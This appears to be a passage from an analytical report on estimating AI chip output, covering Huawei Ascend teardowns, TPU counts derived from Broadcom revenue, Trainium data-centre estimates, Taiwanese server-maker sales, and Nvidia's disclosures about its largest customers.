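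Several explanations fit the finding. Huawei could have stored dies bought before the ban, TSMC could have been making new ones for an intermediary, or SMIC could have copied TSMC's process more closely than expected. Evidence from customer orders favoured an intermediary. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and Reuters' sources said Sophgo had ordered chips matching the one in the 910B, according to TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside*.

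The 910C, Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, joins two 910B dies in one package. TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had finished its first analyses of the chip. In October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TSMC had made the dies in multiple samples. One sample contained memory from Samsung and another from SK Hynix, both of an older type called HBM2E.

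TSMC told Bloomberg that the dies appeared to be the same as those TechInsights had analysed a year earlier, and that it had since stopped making them. TSMC has an interest in giving that account, but it is consistent with the use of older memory. The dies and the memory both suggest that Huawei was drawing on stockpiles.

### What a few samples can establish

Finding a single TSMC die in a teardown changed how analysts estimate Huawei's output. If SMIC had made every die, its capacity would have set the limit, but analysts also have to count the TSMC dies Huawei had stockpiled. A teardown can't show how large that stockpile was, so the estimates come from other sources. SemiAnalysis put it at 2.9 million dies, enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies per package, and fewer after packaging losses and any dies used in 910Bs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million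 Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* gave a lower figure, enough for a million 910Cs if each chip was a single die.

The samples also cannot show what share of 910Cs used TSMC dies. DIGITIMES, citing the *Financial Times*, wrote that SMIC was making the 910C with a yield of nearly 40%. That does not conflict with the teardowns. If SMIC had supplied half of all 910Cs, two chips picked at random would both contain TSMC dies a quarter of the time. More generally, if SMIC's share is *f*, the chance that *n* random samples all contain TSMC dies is:

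(1 − f)ⁿ

With ten such samples and no SMIC die among them, an analyst could say with 95% confidence that SMIC's share was below 26%. Getting that limit under 10% would take about 30 samples. Both figures are optimistic because they assume independent samples, and cards bought from the same reseller may come from the same production batch.

The memory finding has the same weakness. One sample with Samsung memory and one with SK Hynix memory do not imply an even split. If one company had supplied 90% of the memory, two random samples would still include both suppliers 18% of the time. Ahmad and Wagner found this kind of variation in Huawei's phones, where some units of the same 16-gigabyte model contained CXMT memory and others contained Samsung memory.

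Samples also go out of date. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² instead of the 910C's two of about 665 mm², and relies much more on SMIC than the 910C does. One version, the 950PR, probably uses no HBM. Epoch AI bases that partly on a purported photograph in which the memory appears too far from the logic dies to be HBM, which is weaker evidence than a teardown. An analyst who applied the 910C's parts list to all of Huawei's 2026 production would get both the foundry and the memory requirement wrong for much of it.

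## Custom chips estimated from the revenue of design partners

Google long kept its TPUs for its own data centres, so they brought in no sales revenue and were counted in its capital spending, which also covers buildings and Nvidia GPUs. Google designs the overall architecture of the chips. Broadcom, a US chip company, turns it into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and manages supply. Google buys the chips from Broadcom, which records the sale as revenue. An outsider can therefore estimate Google's spending on TPUs from Broadcom's results, then divide it by a price per chip to estimate the number bought. Neither company publishes the spending or the price, so Epoch AI estimates both.

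### Google's spending on TPUs in 2025

Broadcom reports its AI chip revenue every quarter, but the total combines networking chips with custom accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs. For fiscal 2025, which ended on 2 November 2025, the calculation is:

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| AI chip revenue | 20 |
| Custom accelerators, at 65% | 13 |
| Google's purchases, at 90% of those | 11.7 |

Epoch AI rounds the result to $12 billion. Broadcom gave the 65% figure for a single quarter, and Epoch AI applies it to the whole year because the share in 2024 was similar. The 90% has less support. HSBC forecast that Google would account for 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026, when Broadcom would be supplying more customers. From this, Epoch AI infers that Google's share in 2025 was probably above 85%.

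The figures for 2024 provide a check. Broadcom earned $8 billion to $8.5 billion from custom accelerators that year, including $987 million from Meta, the other main customer. Meta disclosed its spending because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on its board. Subtracting that amount leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. Google's total capital spending rose by about 75% in 2025. If its TPU purchases grew at the same rate, they reached $12 billion to $13 billion. Other analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion.

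### What Google pays for a TPU

Epoch AI estimates each TPU's production cost from its parts, as it did for Nvidia's B200, and converts the cost into a price using a gross margin for Broadcom of 50% to 65%. In early 2024, Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, said custom chips could earn a margin similar to the company's overall margin of about 75%. During 2025, Broadcom repeatedly said the margin on custom chips was lower than that, and UBS estimated it at 55%. In early 2026, Tan rejected a suggestion that it had fallen to between 45% and 50%.

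Broadcom's later results support that range. Its chip division had revenue of $20.8 billion and a gross margin of 67% in the quarter to 2 August 2026, and custom accelerators made up about $12.2 billion of the revenue. If the division's other products had a gross margin between 70% and 80%, custom accelerators must have had one between 58% and 65%. Finance chief Amie Thuener first gave the division's margin as 76% in her prepared remarks on the earnings call and corrected it to 67% only while answering questions, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Using 76% would raise the estimated price of a TPU that costs $5,000 to make from roughly $13,000 to more than $21,000.

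Epoch AI's prices exclude networking, which Broadcom counts separately:

| TPU | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price | Chips per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | $700–1,100 | $1,700–3,200 | $2,300 | 435,000 |
| v4 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 | 294,000 |
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 | 370,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 | 167,000 |
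| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 | 244,000 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 | 83,000 |

A semiconductor research firm that Epoch AI does not name gives almost the same prices for the v5e, v5p and v6e, but only $8,000 for the v7. One analyst estimated $13,000 for the v7, and *The Information* reported $12,000. At Epoch AI's production cost, a price of $8,000 would leave Broadcom a margin of 31% to 43%, below even the range that Tan rejected. A higher price is therefore more likely, unless Epoch AI has overestimated what the chip costs to make.

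### Why the mix of generations matters most

Google does not say how many TPUs of each generation it buys, so Epoch AI estimates the mix from product announcements, industry reports and conversations with experts. It believes TPU production switches quickly from one generation to the next, unlike Nvidia's production, where generations overlap for several quarters. It estimates that in 2025 Broadcom mainly supplied the v6e, continued to make the larger v5p at a steady rate, and began producing the v7 in the second half of the year.

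A simplified version of the calculation divides the $12 billion into $7 billion for the v6e, $3 billion for the v5p and $2 billion for the v7. This split is only an illustration, but it fits Epoch AI's description:

- v6e: $7 billion ÷ $4,100 = 1.71 million
- v5p: $3 billion ÷ $6,000 = 0.50 million
- v7: $2 billion ÷ $12,000 = 0.17 million

The total is about 2.4 million TPUs. It falls to 1.8 million if spending was $11 billion and every price is at the top of its range, and rises to 3.1 million if spending was $13 billion and every price is at the bottom. These extremes are more plausible than they would be if the price errors were independent, because an error in Broadcom's margin would move all the prices in the same direction.

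The range still assumes the split between generations is right. Moving another $2 billion from the v6e to the v7 would remove 320,000 chips from the estimate, or 14% of the total. If Google had spent the whole $12 billion on the v6e, it would have bought 2.9 million chips, compared with a million if it had spent everything on the v7. The dispute over the v7's price matters much less for 2025, because few of that year's chips were v7s. A v7 price of $8,000 would add about 83,000 chips.

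The mix has an even larger effect on estimates of computing power. In data that Epoch AI generated in January 2026, the v6e accounted for 10% of the 2.19 million TPUs of 2024 but 27% of their H100-equivalents. That month, Epoch AI revised the mix to assume faster switches between generations and slightly lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margin. According to its *Changelog*, these changes raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5%, their cost by 3% and their computing power by 36%.

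### Broadcom's 2026 results

Broadcom (2026) reported AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter to 2 August and forecast $21.7 billion for the next. Statements on its earnings calls give the share from custom accelerators. For the May quarter, MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) records that networking made up "almost 40%" of AI revenue.

| Quarter ending | AI chip revenue | Custom share | Custom revenue |
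|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2026 | $10.8 billion | just over 60% | about $6.6 billion |
| 2 August 2026 | $16.7 billion | 73% | $12.2 billion |
| 1 November 2026 (forecast) | $21.7 billion | 70% (assumed) | $15.2 billion |

The assumed 70% share for custom chips is based on Tan's remark in June that networking would normally be closer to 30% of AI revenue. The share can change substantially in one quarter. An analyst who kept using 65% would have underestimated custom revenue in the August quarter by $1.3 billion, or 11%.

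If all $12.2 billion had been spent on v7s at $12,000 each, Broadcom would have sold about a million of them. At $8,000 each, it would have sold 1.5 million, so the disagreement over the v7's price is now one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

Tan also said that XPU shipments were up more than 3.5 times on the year before, almost certainly referring to revenue rather than the number of chips. Broadcom's AI revenue was about $5.2 billion in the same quarter of 2025. If custom accelerators made up 65% of that, they brought in $3.4 billion, and the $12.2 billion a year later is 3.6 times as much. If the number of chips had grown 3.5 times while production moved from the v6e to the v7, which costs roughly three times as much, revenue would have grown much more.

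Broadcom expects AI revenue of $58 billion for the full fiscal year. If custom chips make up 65% to 73% of that, they would bring in $38 billion to $42 billion, enough for 3.1 million to 3.5 million v7s. DIGITIMES's forecasts imply a similar number, 3.4 million Google accelerators in calendar 2026. The comparison is rough because Broadcom's revenue includes chips for other companies and the mix of TPUs is changing again. Broadcom has begun shipping the v8i, which has more memory than the v7 and probably costs more.

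### TPUs for other buyers, and a second supplier

By the summer of 2026, Google was no longer the only large buyer of Broadcom's accelerators. In the August quarter, Broadcom delivered TPU v7s "in high volume to both Anthropic and Google" and shipped Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. A count of all TPUs therefore has to include Anthropic's but leave out OpenAI's chips, and an estimate of Google's purchases has to leave out Anthropic's TPUs as well. Broadcom does not break its revenue down by customer, so the 90% share assumed for 2025 cannot simply be applied to later years. Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, expects Anthropic to become the largest customer for custom accelerators in 2027.

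Anthropic's first order also raised the possibility that Broadcom's revenue would include complete racks. In September 2025, Tan announced orders worth more than $10 billion for "AI racks based on our XPUs" from an unnamed customer (AllMind AI, *Q3 2025 Broadcom Inc Earnings Call*, 2025). In December, he identified the customer as Anthropic and the chips as Google's TPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). At $12,000 each, $10 billion would buy about 830,000 v7s. If networking and other rack parts made up 30% of the price, it would buy only about 580,000.

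Asked in June 2026 whether racks were affecting margins, Tan replied, "No rack. It's all chips." This suggests that estimators do not need to subtract rack parts from Broadcom's 2026 revenue, although Tan did not explain what had happened to the rack order.

Google has started selling TPUs itself. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* (2026) reports that Google delivered its first TPU systems to customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026 and expects to record most of the revenue from its existing agreements in 2027. When Google sells a TPU that Broadcom supplied, the chip counts towards both companies' revenue. Google is also stockpiling TPUs for these sales, so some of those that Broadcom has sold are not yet in use.

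MediaTek's work on the TPU v8t creates the opposite problem, an undercount, because Broadcom's revenue includes none of those chips. The omission probably made little difference through the summer of 2026. Tan said in September that Broadcom was already shipping the v8i ahead of MediaTek's v8t, though as a competitor he had reason to stress the delay. But if MediaTek supplies 3.6 million of the 8 million TPUs that DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027, an estimate based on Broadcom alone would miss 45% of them. To count them, estimators would need MediaTek's TPU revenue and a separate price for the v8t.

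Broadcom now describes many of its orders in gigawatts of data-centre power, including one gigawatt of v7s for Anthropic in 2026 and five gigawatts of v8is in 2027. These figures are hard to convert into chips because estimates of revenue per gigawatt vary. On the September call, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein calculated from Broadcom's forecasts that it would earn $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. An analyst on the June call had recalled an earlier range of $15 billion to $20 billion. If networking accounts for 30% of the revenue and a v7 costs $12,000, a gigawatt could represent 640,000 to 1.2 million chips. Tan replied to Rasgon that customers might not deploy all of those gigawatts within the forecast period, so Rasgon's figure is probably too low.

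### Amazon's Trainium2: 2.5 million or 1.4 million?

The revenue of design partners is much less useful for estimating shipments of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs, which develops Trainium with support from Marvell and Alchip. SemiAnalysis reports that Amazon bargains hard with its suppliers and that its partners earn much less profit than Broadcom does on TPUs. It estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000.

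To estimate the number of chips from a partner's revenue, an analyst would need to know how much of that $4,000 per chip the partner collects. A billion dollars of Trainium revenue would represent 250,000 chips if the partner collected the full amount, but a million if it collected only $1,000 per chip. Marvell's total revenue is an even poorer guide because it includes sales of networking and data-processing chips.

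Epoch AI therefore turned to data centres. Amazon and its largest Trainium customer, Anthropic, have built two campuses under a programme called Project Rainier. From satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch AI estimated that the campuses had about a million Trainium2s running at the end of 2025. It scaled this up to allow for chips elsewhere, and in early January 2026 it published a total of 2.5 million. It noted in its data that it was "relatively confident" that the true number was above two million.

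On 5 February, Amazon announced that Trainium2 was "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". On the earnings call, it said "over 1.4 million". "Landed" could mean delivered or running, and the figure appears to describe early February, not the end of December. Epoch AI thinks these ambiguities could add an error of about 10%, and in March Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million.

Epoch AI has since published the data-centre reasoning as a model with explicit ranges:

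| Input | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2s at New Carlisle, Indiana | 714,000 | 500,000–1 million |
| Trainium2s at Madison, Mississippi | 320,000 | 190,000–540,000 |
| The two campuses' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s | – | 70–85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s | – | 60–90% |
| **All Trainium2s** | **1.9 million** | **1.3–2.7 million** |

Amazon's figure falls near the bottom of the final range. Epoch AI does not say which assumptions failed, but judging by its numbers, the main error was probably in the share of chips outside the two campuses. If the campuses held 1.03 million chips, a total of 2.5 million would have put nearly 1.5 million elsewhere, while Amazon's total leaves fewer than 400,000. The campuses would then account for 74% of all Trainium2s, which requires both of the shares in the table to be near the top of their ranges. Epoch AI had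 little evidence for Anthropic's share, which it calls a "rough guess".

The counts at the campuses may also have been too high. Epoch AI's revised timeline shows Amazon receiving a total of about 750,000 Trainium2s by mid-2025, with 300,000 in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025. But its data-centre research had put 750,000 at the two campuses alone by then, which would leave none for Amazon's own services or for the Trainium capacity Anthropic was using before the campuses opened. Either the campuses had fewer chips at that point, or Amazon received more of its chips early than in the revised timeline.

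An older forecast based on packaging came much closer. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley predicted that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis's production chart suggests that output in 2024 was about a quarter of the 2025 level, or 275,000, which would bring the total to just under 1.4 million. Some of this agreement is luck, since the forecast was almost a year old by the end of 2025 and chips leave the packaging line well before they reach a data centre. Morgan Stanley also expected TSMC to produce 180,000 units of the next model, Trainium3, in 2025. Epoch AI leaves Trainium3 out for lack of evidence and acknowledges that its total for Amazon may be too low.

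Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million chips in 2024, but that figure also includes older Trainium chips and Inferentia, Amazon's line for running models. Subtracting 300,000 Trainium2s leaves a million older chips, while SemiAnalysis's chart implies only about 200,000. Omdia may have counted more Trainium2s than other analysts did. Amazon's total for 2024 and 2025 is 1.6 million chips using the lower count of older chips and 2.4 million using the higher one. The difference in computing power is smaller, because the older chips are only about 30% as powerful as a Trainium2. They would make up 4% of Amazon's total computing power on the low count and 18% on the high one.

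### Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia

Meta, which develops its MTIA accelerators with Broadcom, said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of them. Because Meta had only recently launched the MTIA 300, most were probably the older MTIA 100 and 200, which each have a small fraction of an H100's computing power.

Meta's $987 million of spending with Broadcom in 2024 is consistent with that statement. If an MTIA chip cost the same as a TPU v4i, the cheapest chip in Epoch AI's table, Meta could have bought about 430,000 with that money. But the price is a guess, and Meta may have spent some of the money on networking chips.

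MTIA's share of Broadcom's revenue should grow. Broadcom expected to begin production shipments of a new MTIA chip in the quarter to 1 November 2026 and plans to deliver three generations by the end of 2027. It also has an order for a gigawatt of MTIA chips and networking, with deliveries due to start in the second half of 2027. As MTIA's share grows, estimators who subtract only OpenAI's chips from Broadcom's custom-chip revenue will overcount TPUs.

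Microsoft has deployed some of its own Maia accelerators, but too little information is public to estimate how many. Epoch AI leaves Maia and MTIA out of its sales data, along with chips from Intel and several start-ups. It thinks all the omitted chips together probably provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. The chips it counts totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so a 10% share for the omitted chips would be about 2.2 million.

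## Server makers' sales and rack shipments

Four Taiwanese companies assemble many of the servers and racks that contain Nvidia's GPUs. Hon Hai, better known as Foxconn, is the world's largest contract electronics maker and also assembles Apple's devices. Quanta and Wistron make notebook computers as well as servers. Wiwynn, a Wistron subsidiary, builds servers for cloud companies. The four companies mount GPUs and other processors in trays, fit the trays into a rack with switches, power supplies and cooling, and test the assembled rack. The industry calls a finished tray Level 10 and a finished rack Level 11.

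Taiwan requires listed companies to publish each month's revenue by the tenth of the next month. Nvidia reports only once a quarter, so the server makers' sales are the most frequent public indicator of how many AI systems are leaving the factories. These were the latest figures in early December 2026, converted at about NT$33 to the dollar:

| Company | Period | NT$ billion | US$ billion | Change on a year earlier |
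|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hon Hai | November 2026 | 1,260.8 | 38.2 | +49% |
| Quanta | October 2026 | 353.3 | 10.7 | +104% |
| Wistron, including Wiwynn | October 2026 | 402.6 | 12.2 | +118% |
| Wiwynn alone | July–September 2026 | 434.6 | 13.2 | +63% |

The Hon Hai figure comes from IT之家's *鸿海精密 11 月销售额达 1.26 万亿新台币创新高，同比增长 49%* (2026) and the others from 黃 (2026), in *廣達10月營收年增翻倍！前10月突破3.3兆元 緯創緊追在後*.

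All of these totals except Wiwynn's include large amounts of consumer electronics. Cloud and networking products made up 54% of Hon Hai's revenue in the third quarter (EconoTimes, *Hon Hai Posts Record Quarterly Profit as Cloud and Networking Lead Sales*, 2026). Hon Hai's monthly statements describe the growth of its product groups only in words. Its October revenue was about NT$147 billion higher than September's, but *Foxconn October revenue tops NT$1.3T on consumer and AI demand* (Tu, 2026) lists consumer devices, computers and components among the products that grew strongly, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the increase came from AI racks.

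Quanta publishes its notebook shipments, which helps separate the effects of notebooks and servers on its revenue. In April 2026 its revenue fell 6% from the month before. In the Morgan Stanley research note *GB200/300 NVL72 Racks in April 2026*, Kao, Shih and Yen (2026) attribute the fall mainly to a 34% drop in notebooks and estimate that Quanta's rack shipments hardly changed. In October, revenue rose 8.6% even though notebook shipments fell 36%.

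### From sales to racks to GPUs

The calculation has two steps:

- racks = (revenue − revenue from other products) ÷ revenue per rack
- GPUs = racks × 72

Quanta's April revenue was NT$340 billion, or about $10.3 billion at the same exchange rate. It shipped 3.5 million notebooks, which at a guessed $500 each brought in $1.75 billion, leaving $8.55 billion. If all of that came from GB300 racks at Morgan Stanley's estimated price of $3.99 million each, Quanta sold about 2,140 racks. Kao and colleagues estimate about 2,100.

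The match is suspiciously close, because the calculation leaves no revenue for Quanta's ordinary servers, Apple Watches or other products. If those brought in $2 billion, the remaining revenue would cover only about 1,640 racks at $3.99 million each. Either Quanta shipped fewer racks than Morgan Stanley estimates, or it booked less than that price for many of them.

Analysts therefore don't rely on revenue alone. Morgan Stanley bases at least some of its rack counts on enquiries in the supply chain, and monthly revenue helps to show whether the answers are plausible. For April 2026, its estimates convert into GPUs as follows:

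| Server maker | Racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hon Hai | 3,700 | 266,000 |
| Quanta | 2,100 | 151,000 |
| Wistron | 1,300–1,400 | 94,000–101,000 |
| Others (the remainder) | 1,100–1,200 | 79,000–86,000 |
| **All** | **8,300** | **598,000** |

### Whose GPUs are they?

A server maker's revenue per rack depends on who buys the GPUs. Foxconn described two kinds of deal in August 2024, according to DIGITIMES. In a "buy and sell" deal, the server maker buys the GPUs and resells them as part of the rack, so its revenue includes their full value. In a "consign" deal, the customer supplies the GPUs, and the server maker's revenue covers only its own work and any other parts it provides.

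The difference is enormous. stock-llm-wiki's *VR200 Vera Rubin NVL72 機櫃 BOM 全拆解與 ODM 供應鏈格局* (2026), a summary of Morgan Stanley's research, breaks down the $3.99 million price of a GB300 rack. The GPUs account for $2.52 million of it, and the server maker adds only about $108,000 of value. The same billion dollars of revenue could therefore represent very different numbers of chips:

| What the server maker books | Revenue per rack | Racks per $1 billion | GPUs per $1 billion |
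|---|---|---|---|
| The whole rack | $3.99 million | 250 | 18,000 |
| Everything except the GPUs | $1.47 million | 678 | 49,000 |
| Only its added value | $0.11 million | 9,241 | 665,000 |

Few deals are likely to look like the last row, but consignment is spreading. Morgan Stanley (2026) reported in May that Hon Hai and then Quanta had raised the subject with investors. Quanta expected to move some projects to consignment in the second half of the year, though the bank did not know what share. A server maker making this change could ship more racks while its revenue stayed flat.

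A sudden rise in a server maker's gross margin alongside weak revenue would be a reason to suspect consignment, which leaves the GPUs out of the company's revenue. A company that earns $108,000 on a $3.99 million rack has a margin of 2.7%, but the margin rises to 7.3% if the GPUs are left out. Quanta's overall gross margin was 5.0% in the second quarter of 2026 and Wistron's was 5.7%. It is hard to infer much from those levels because both companies also sell other products with different margins.

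Vera Rubin racks introduce an error in the other direction because they sell for more than GB300 racks. Morgan Stanley expects a Vera Rubin rack to sell for $7.8 million, or about $6.7 million if the cloud company buys some of the memory itself. At the higher price, $1 billion in sales is about 128 racks. An analyst who keeps dividing sales by the GB300 price will count almost two racks for every Vera Rubin rack shipped.

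### The same rack in two sets of accounts

Wistron's group revenue includes Wiwynn's, so adding the two companies' revenues counts Wiwynn's sales twice. In the third quarter of 2026, that mistake would have added NT$435 billion to Wistron's NT$1,149 billion.

Much of Wistron's output for the NVL72 consists of computing trays, which still have to go into a rack. Morgan Stanley converts the trays into "rack equivalents" and includes them in its total as soon as Wistron ships them. Kao and colleagues warn that deliveries to final customers are probably lower than their total, because they don't allow for the time needed to assemble and test the racks. If another server maker on the list completes the rack, it could also be counted twice.

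Nvidia's plans for server assembly could make the revenue figures even harder to add up. Lee and Hsiao reported in *Nvidia to centralize AI server assembly with select manufacturers* (November 2025) that Wistron, Quanta and Hon Hai would handle assembly for Nvidia. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Preparing to Sell Full AI Server Systems in 2026* (2025) relayed an analyst's suggestion that Nvidia would supply finished trays directly, starting with Vera Rubin. One server maker would then sell trays to Nvidia, which would sell them to another server maker for rack assembly. If both server makers booked the full value of the hardware, Taiwan's monthly revenue figures would count the same GPUs twice.

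### Forecasts for 2025

Estimates of NVL72 shipments in 2025 fell by more than half before production had properly started:

| Source of estimate | Date | Previous estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts quoted by DIGITIMES | January 2025 | 50,000–80,000 | 25,000–35,000 |
| Morgan Stanley | February 2025 | 30,000–35,000 | 20,000–25,000 |
| Morgan Stanley | December 2025 | 28,000 | 27,300 |
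| Morgan Stanley | May 2026 | 27,300 | about 29,000 |

Tom's Hardware reported the January figures in *Analysts halve Nvidia Blackwell cabinet shipment forecasts for 2025*. Saleem reports in *Here Is What Wall Street Analysts Are Forecasting About NVIDIA’s GB200* that HSBC also cut its forecast from 35,000 racks to 30,000.

Production problems explain some of the cuts. TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks May Delay in Shipment(4Q24 and 1Q25)* (2024) warned in December 2024 that shipments might slip to the second and third quarters of 2025 because of the rack's high-speed connections and cooling. Morgan Stanley's February cut had more to do with demand. A machine-translated account on the industry forum SemiWiki cites slower growth in Microsoft's capital spending and more efficient AI models as reasons. The demand worries proved exaggerated, and the final count was 16% above the top of the bank's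 new range.

The units in press reports of these forecasts need checking. GuruFocus' *NVIDIA (NVDA) Faces GB200 Shipment Downgrade Amid Cloud Computing Cycle Concerns* (2025) described Morgan Stanley's forecast of 20,000 to 25,000 racks as a number of chips. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so the forecast number of GPUs was 72 times larger.

Output rose unevenly after that. The three main server makers shipped about 2,500 racks in June 2025 and 2,000 in July, according to Morgan Stanley's *Why did GB200 NVL72 rack shipments fall in July?* (2025). Lee and Hsiao, in *Nvidia's server rack transition delays revenue growth*, linked the summer slowdown to the change from the GB200 to the GB300. Monthly output reached 5,500 racks in November, 29% more than in October, according to Morgan Stanley research cited in Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA GB200/300 NVL72 rack monthly shipment statistics, expected to triple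 next year?* (2025).

Those monthly figures also show that many shipped racks can still be waiting to be installed. October's output was about 4,300 racks. If December's was at least as high as November's, the last three months accounted for more than half of the 29,000 racks shipped in 2025. If every rack had taken three months to install, fewer than half would have been running at the end of the year.

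The figure of 29,000 racks is an estimate. It changed by 1,700 racks, or about 120,000 GPUs, after the year had ended, and none of the companies involved has published a total that would confirm or correct it.

### Forecasts for 2026

In December 2025, Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast from 60,000–70,000 racks to 70,000–80,000. It still held that forecast in July, according to 三立新聞網's *GB系列機櫃全年出8萬台！鴻海、廣達、緯創目標價出爐 這檔最受青睞*. The forecast covers only GB200 and GB300 racks and seems to assume that their production slows later in the year. Manufacturers produced about 16,900 racks in March and April combined. Eight more months at April's rate would bring the total to 83,000, not counting January and February.

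In November 2026, Nomura cut its forecast for the year to 60,000 NVL72 racks because of production constraints on Rubin, and raised its 2027 forecast to 75,000, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). Nomura's and Morgan Stanley's figures may differ partly because Morgan Stanley includes Wistron's trays.

A third estimate can be derived from TrendForce's forecast. TrendForce expects NVL72 racks to be worth more than $710 billion in 2027, up 214% from 2026, according to 金融界's *集邦咨询：英伟达(NVDA.US)AI机柜产品世代交替 预估2027年NVL72产值贡献可突破7100亿美元* (2026). That implies about $226 billion in 2026, or around 57,000 racks at $3.99 million each, which is close to Nomura's figure. The number of racks would be lower if many were the more expensive Vera Rubin model.

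The forecasters disagree more about growth in 2027. TrendForce expects rack numbers to rise by more than 50%, compared with 25% in Nomura's figures. Hon Hai has told investors to expect "high double digit growth" in its own AI rack shipments, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026). That guidance is compatible with either forecast.

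### Testing the racks against Nvidia's own count

The 29,000 racks shipped in 2025 held 2.09 million GPUs, at 72 per rack. Jensen Huang's slide put Blackwell shipments at 3 million packages through October 2025. The rack-based total is 30% lower, even though it covers two more months. Through October, it would be no more than about 18,000 racks, or 1.3 million GPUs. Epoch AI's revenue-based estimate of 2.54 million packages is much closer to Nvidia's 3 million.

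Nvidia sells some Blackwells for ordinary servers with x86 processors (the kind made by Intel and AMD) rather than for the NVL72. Tom's Hardware noted that the January forecasts left these servers out. Epoch AI believes the NVL72 is by far the most popular form, so the x86 servers probably cannot account for the entire gap.

Timing could explain the rest. Nvidia counts a GPU as shipped before a server maker has built it into a rack. All 3 million packages would fill 41,700 racks, 12,700 more than the industry built in 2025. At the production rates of November 2025 and spring 2026, building the additional racks would have taken another six to ten weeks after the end of the year. The last GPUs shipped by October would then not have been installed until at least mid-February, a long delay for such expensive parts. But if a quarter of the Blackwells went into other servers, the remaining 2.25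 million would need 31,250 racks, which the server makers would have finished in the first half of January. The two explanations together are therefore more convincing than either alone. Morgan Stanley's count may also be too low.

For 2026, the same comparison gives nearly the opposite result. The 16,900 racks of March and April contained 1.2 million GPUs, but the revenue method gave only about 1.4 million for Nvidia's entire quarter to 26 April. That would leave about 200,000 for February and for all servers other than NVL72s. Server makers may have been using up GPUs that Nvidia had shipped in 2025, in which case these racks contained some of the chips missing from the 2025 racks. Morgan Stanley may also have counted Wistron's trays too early. The revenue method's price of $43,200 per GPU may also be too high. Morgan Stanley's breakdown of the GB300 rack lists the GPUs at $35,000 each,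 and at that price Nvidia would have sold about 1.7 million in the quarter.

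## What sellers report about their largest customers

Chip companies' own filings are the best official evidence of who buys accelerators, although they rarely include the buyers' names. ASC 280, the US accounting standard on business segments, requires a listed company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue. The company must report the amount and the segment that made the sales, but it doesn't have to name the customer.

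The threshold is a share of total revenue, so it rises as the seller grows. For Nvidia, the 10% threshold was $4.4 billion in the quarter to April 2025 and $11.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026. With GB300s costing $43,200 each and a fifth of its spending going to networking, a company could now buy more than 200,000 GPUs in a quarter without reaching the threshold.

### Nvidia's anonymous customers

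Nvidia reports these figures in its quarterly and annual filings. The annual percentages below come from its *Segment Information*, and those for the April quarters come from its *Form 10-Q* (2026). The dollar amounts are the percentages multiplied by total revenue.

| Period | Direct customers at 10% or more | Approximate purchases ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 13% | 7.9 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 12%, 11%, 11% | 15.7, 14.4, 14.4 |
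| Fiscal 2026 | 22%, 14% | 47.5, 30.2 |
| Quarter to April 2025 | 16%, 14% | 7.0, 6.2 |
| Quarter to July 2025 | 23%, 16% | 10.8, 7.5 |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 21%, 17%, 16% | 17.1, 13.9, 13.1 |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 16% | 15.4 |
| Six months to July 2026 | 16%, 15%, 13% | 28.5, 26.7, 23.1 |

The last two rows come from *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) by EconoTimes, which notes that the rows don't show which of the three half-year customers accounted for 16% of sales in the July quarter. Adding the April figures shows which one it was, provided Nvidia listed every customer above 10%.

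The largest customer of the half-year must be the one that accounted for 16% of revenue in the July quarter. The largest customer bought at least $27.6 billion over the half-year, allowing for rounding. A customer that accounted for less than 10% of July-quarter revenue bought less than $9.6 billion in that quarter, and no customer bought more than $17.5 billion in the April quarter, so such a customer bought less than $27.1 billion in total.

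It cannot also be the customer that bought 21% in the April quarter, because its purchases over the two quarters would then total 18% of half-year revenue. The 21% customer must be the one at 15% for the half-year, since the remaining customer could not have bought that much. Its purchases therefore fell from about $17 billion to between $8.2 billion and $9.6 billion the next quarter, while Nvidia's total revenue rose 18%. Because a customer's purchases can change this much between quarters, its share in a single quarter is a poor guide to its share of the year.

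### Direct and indirect customers

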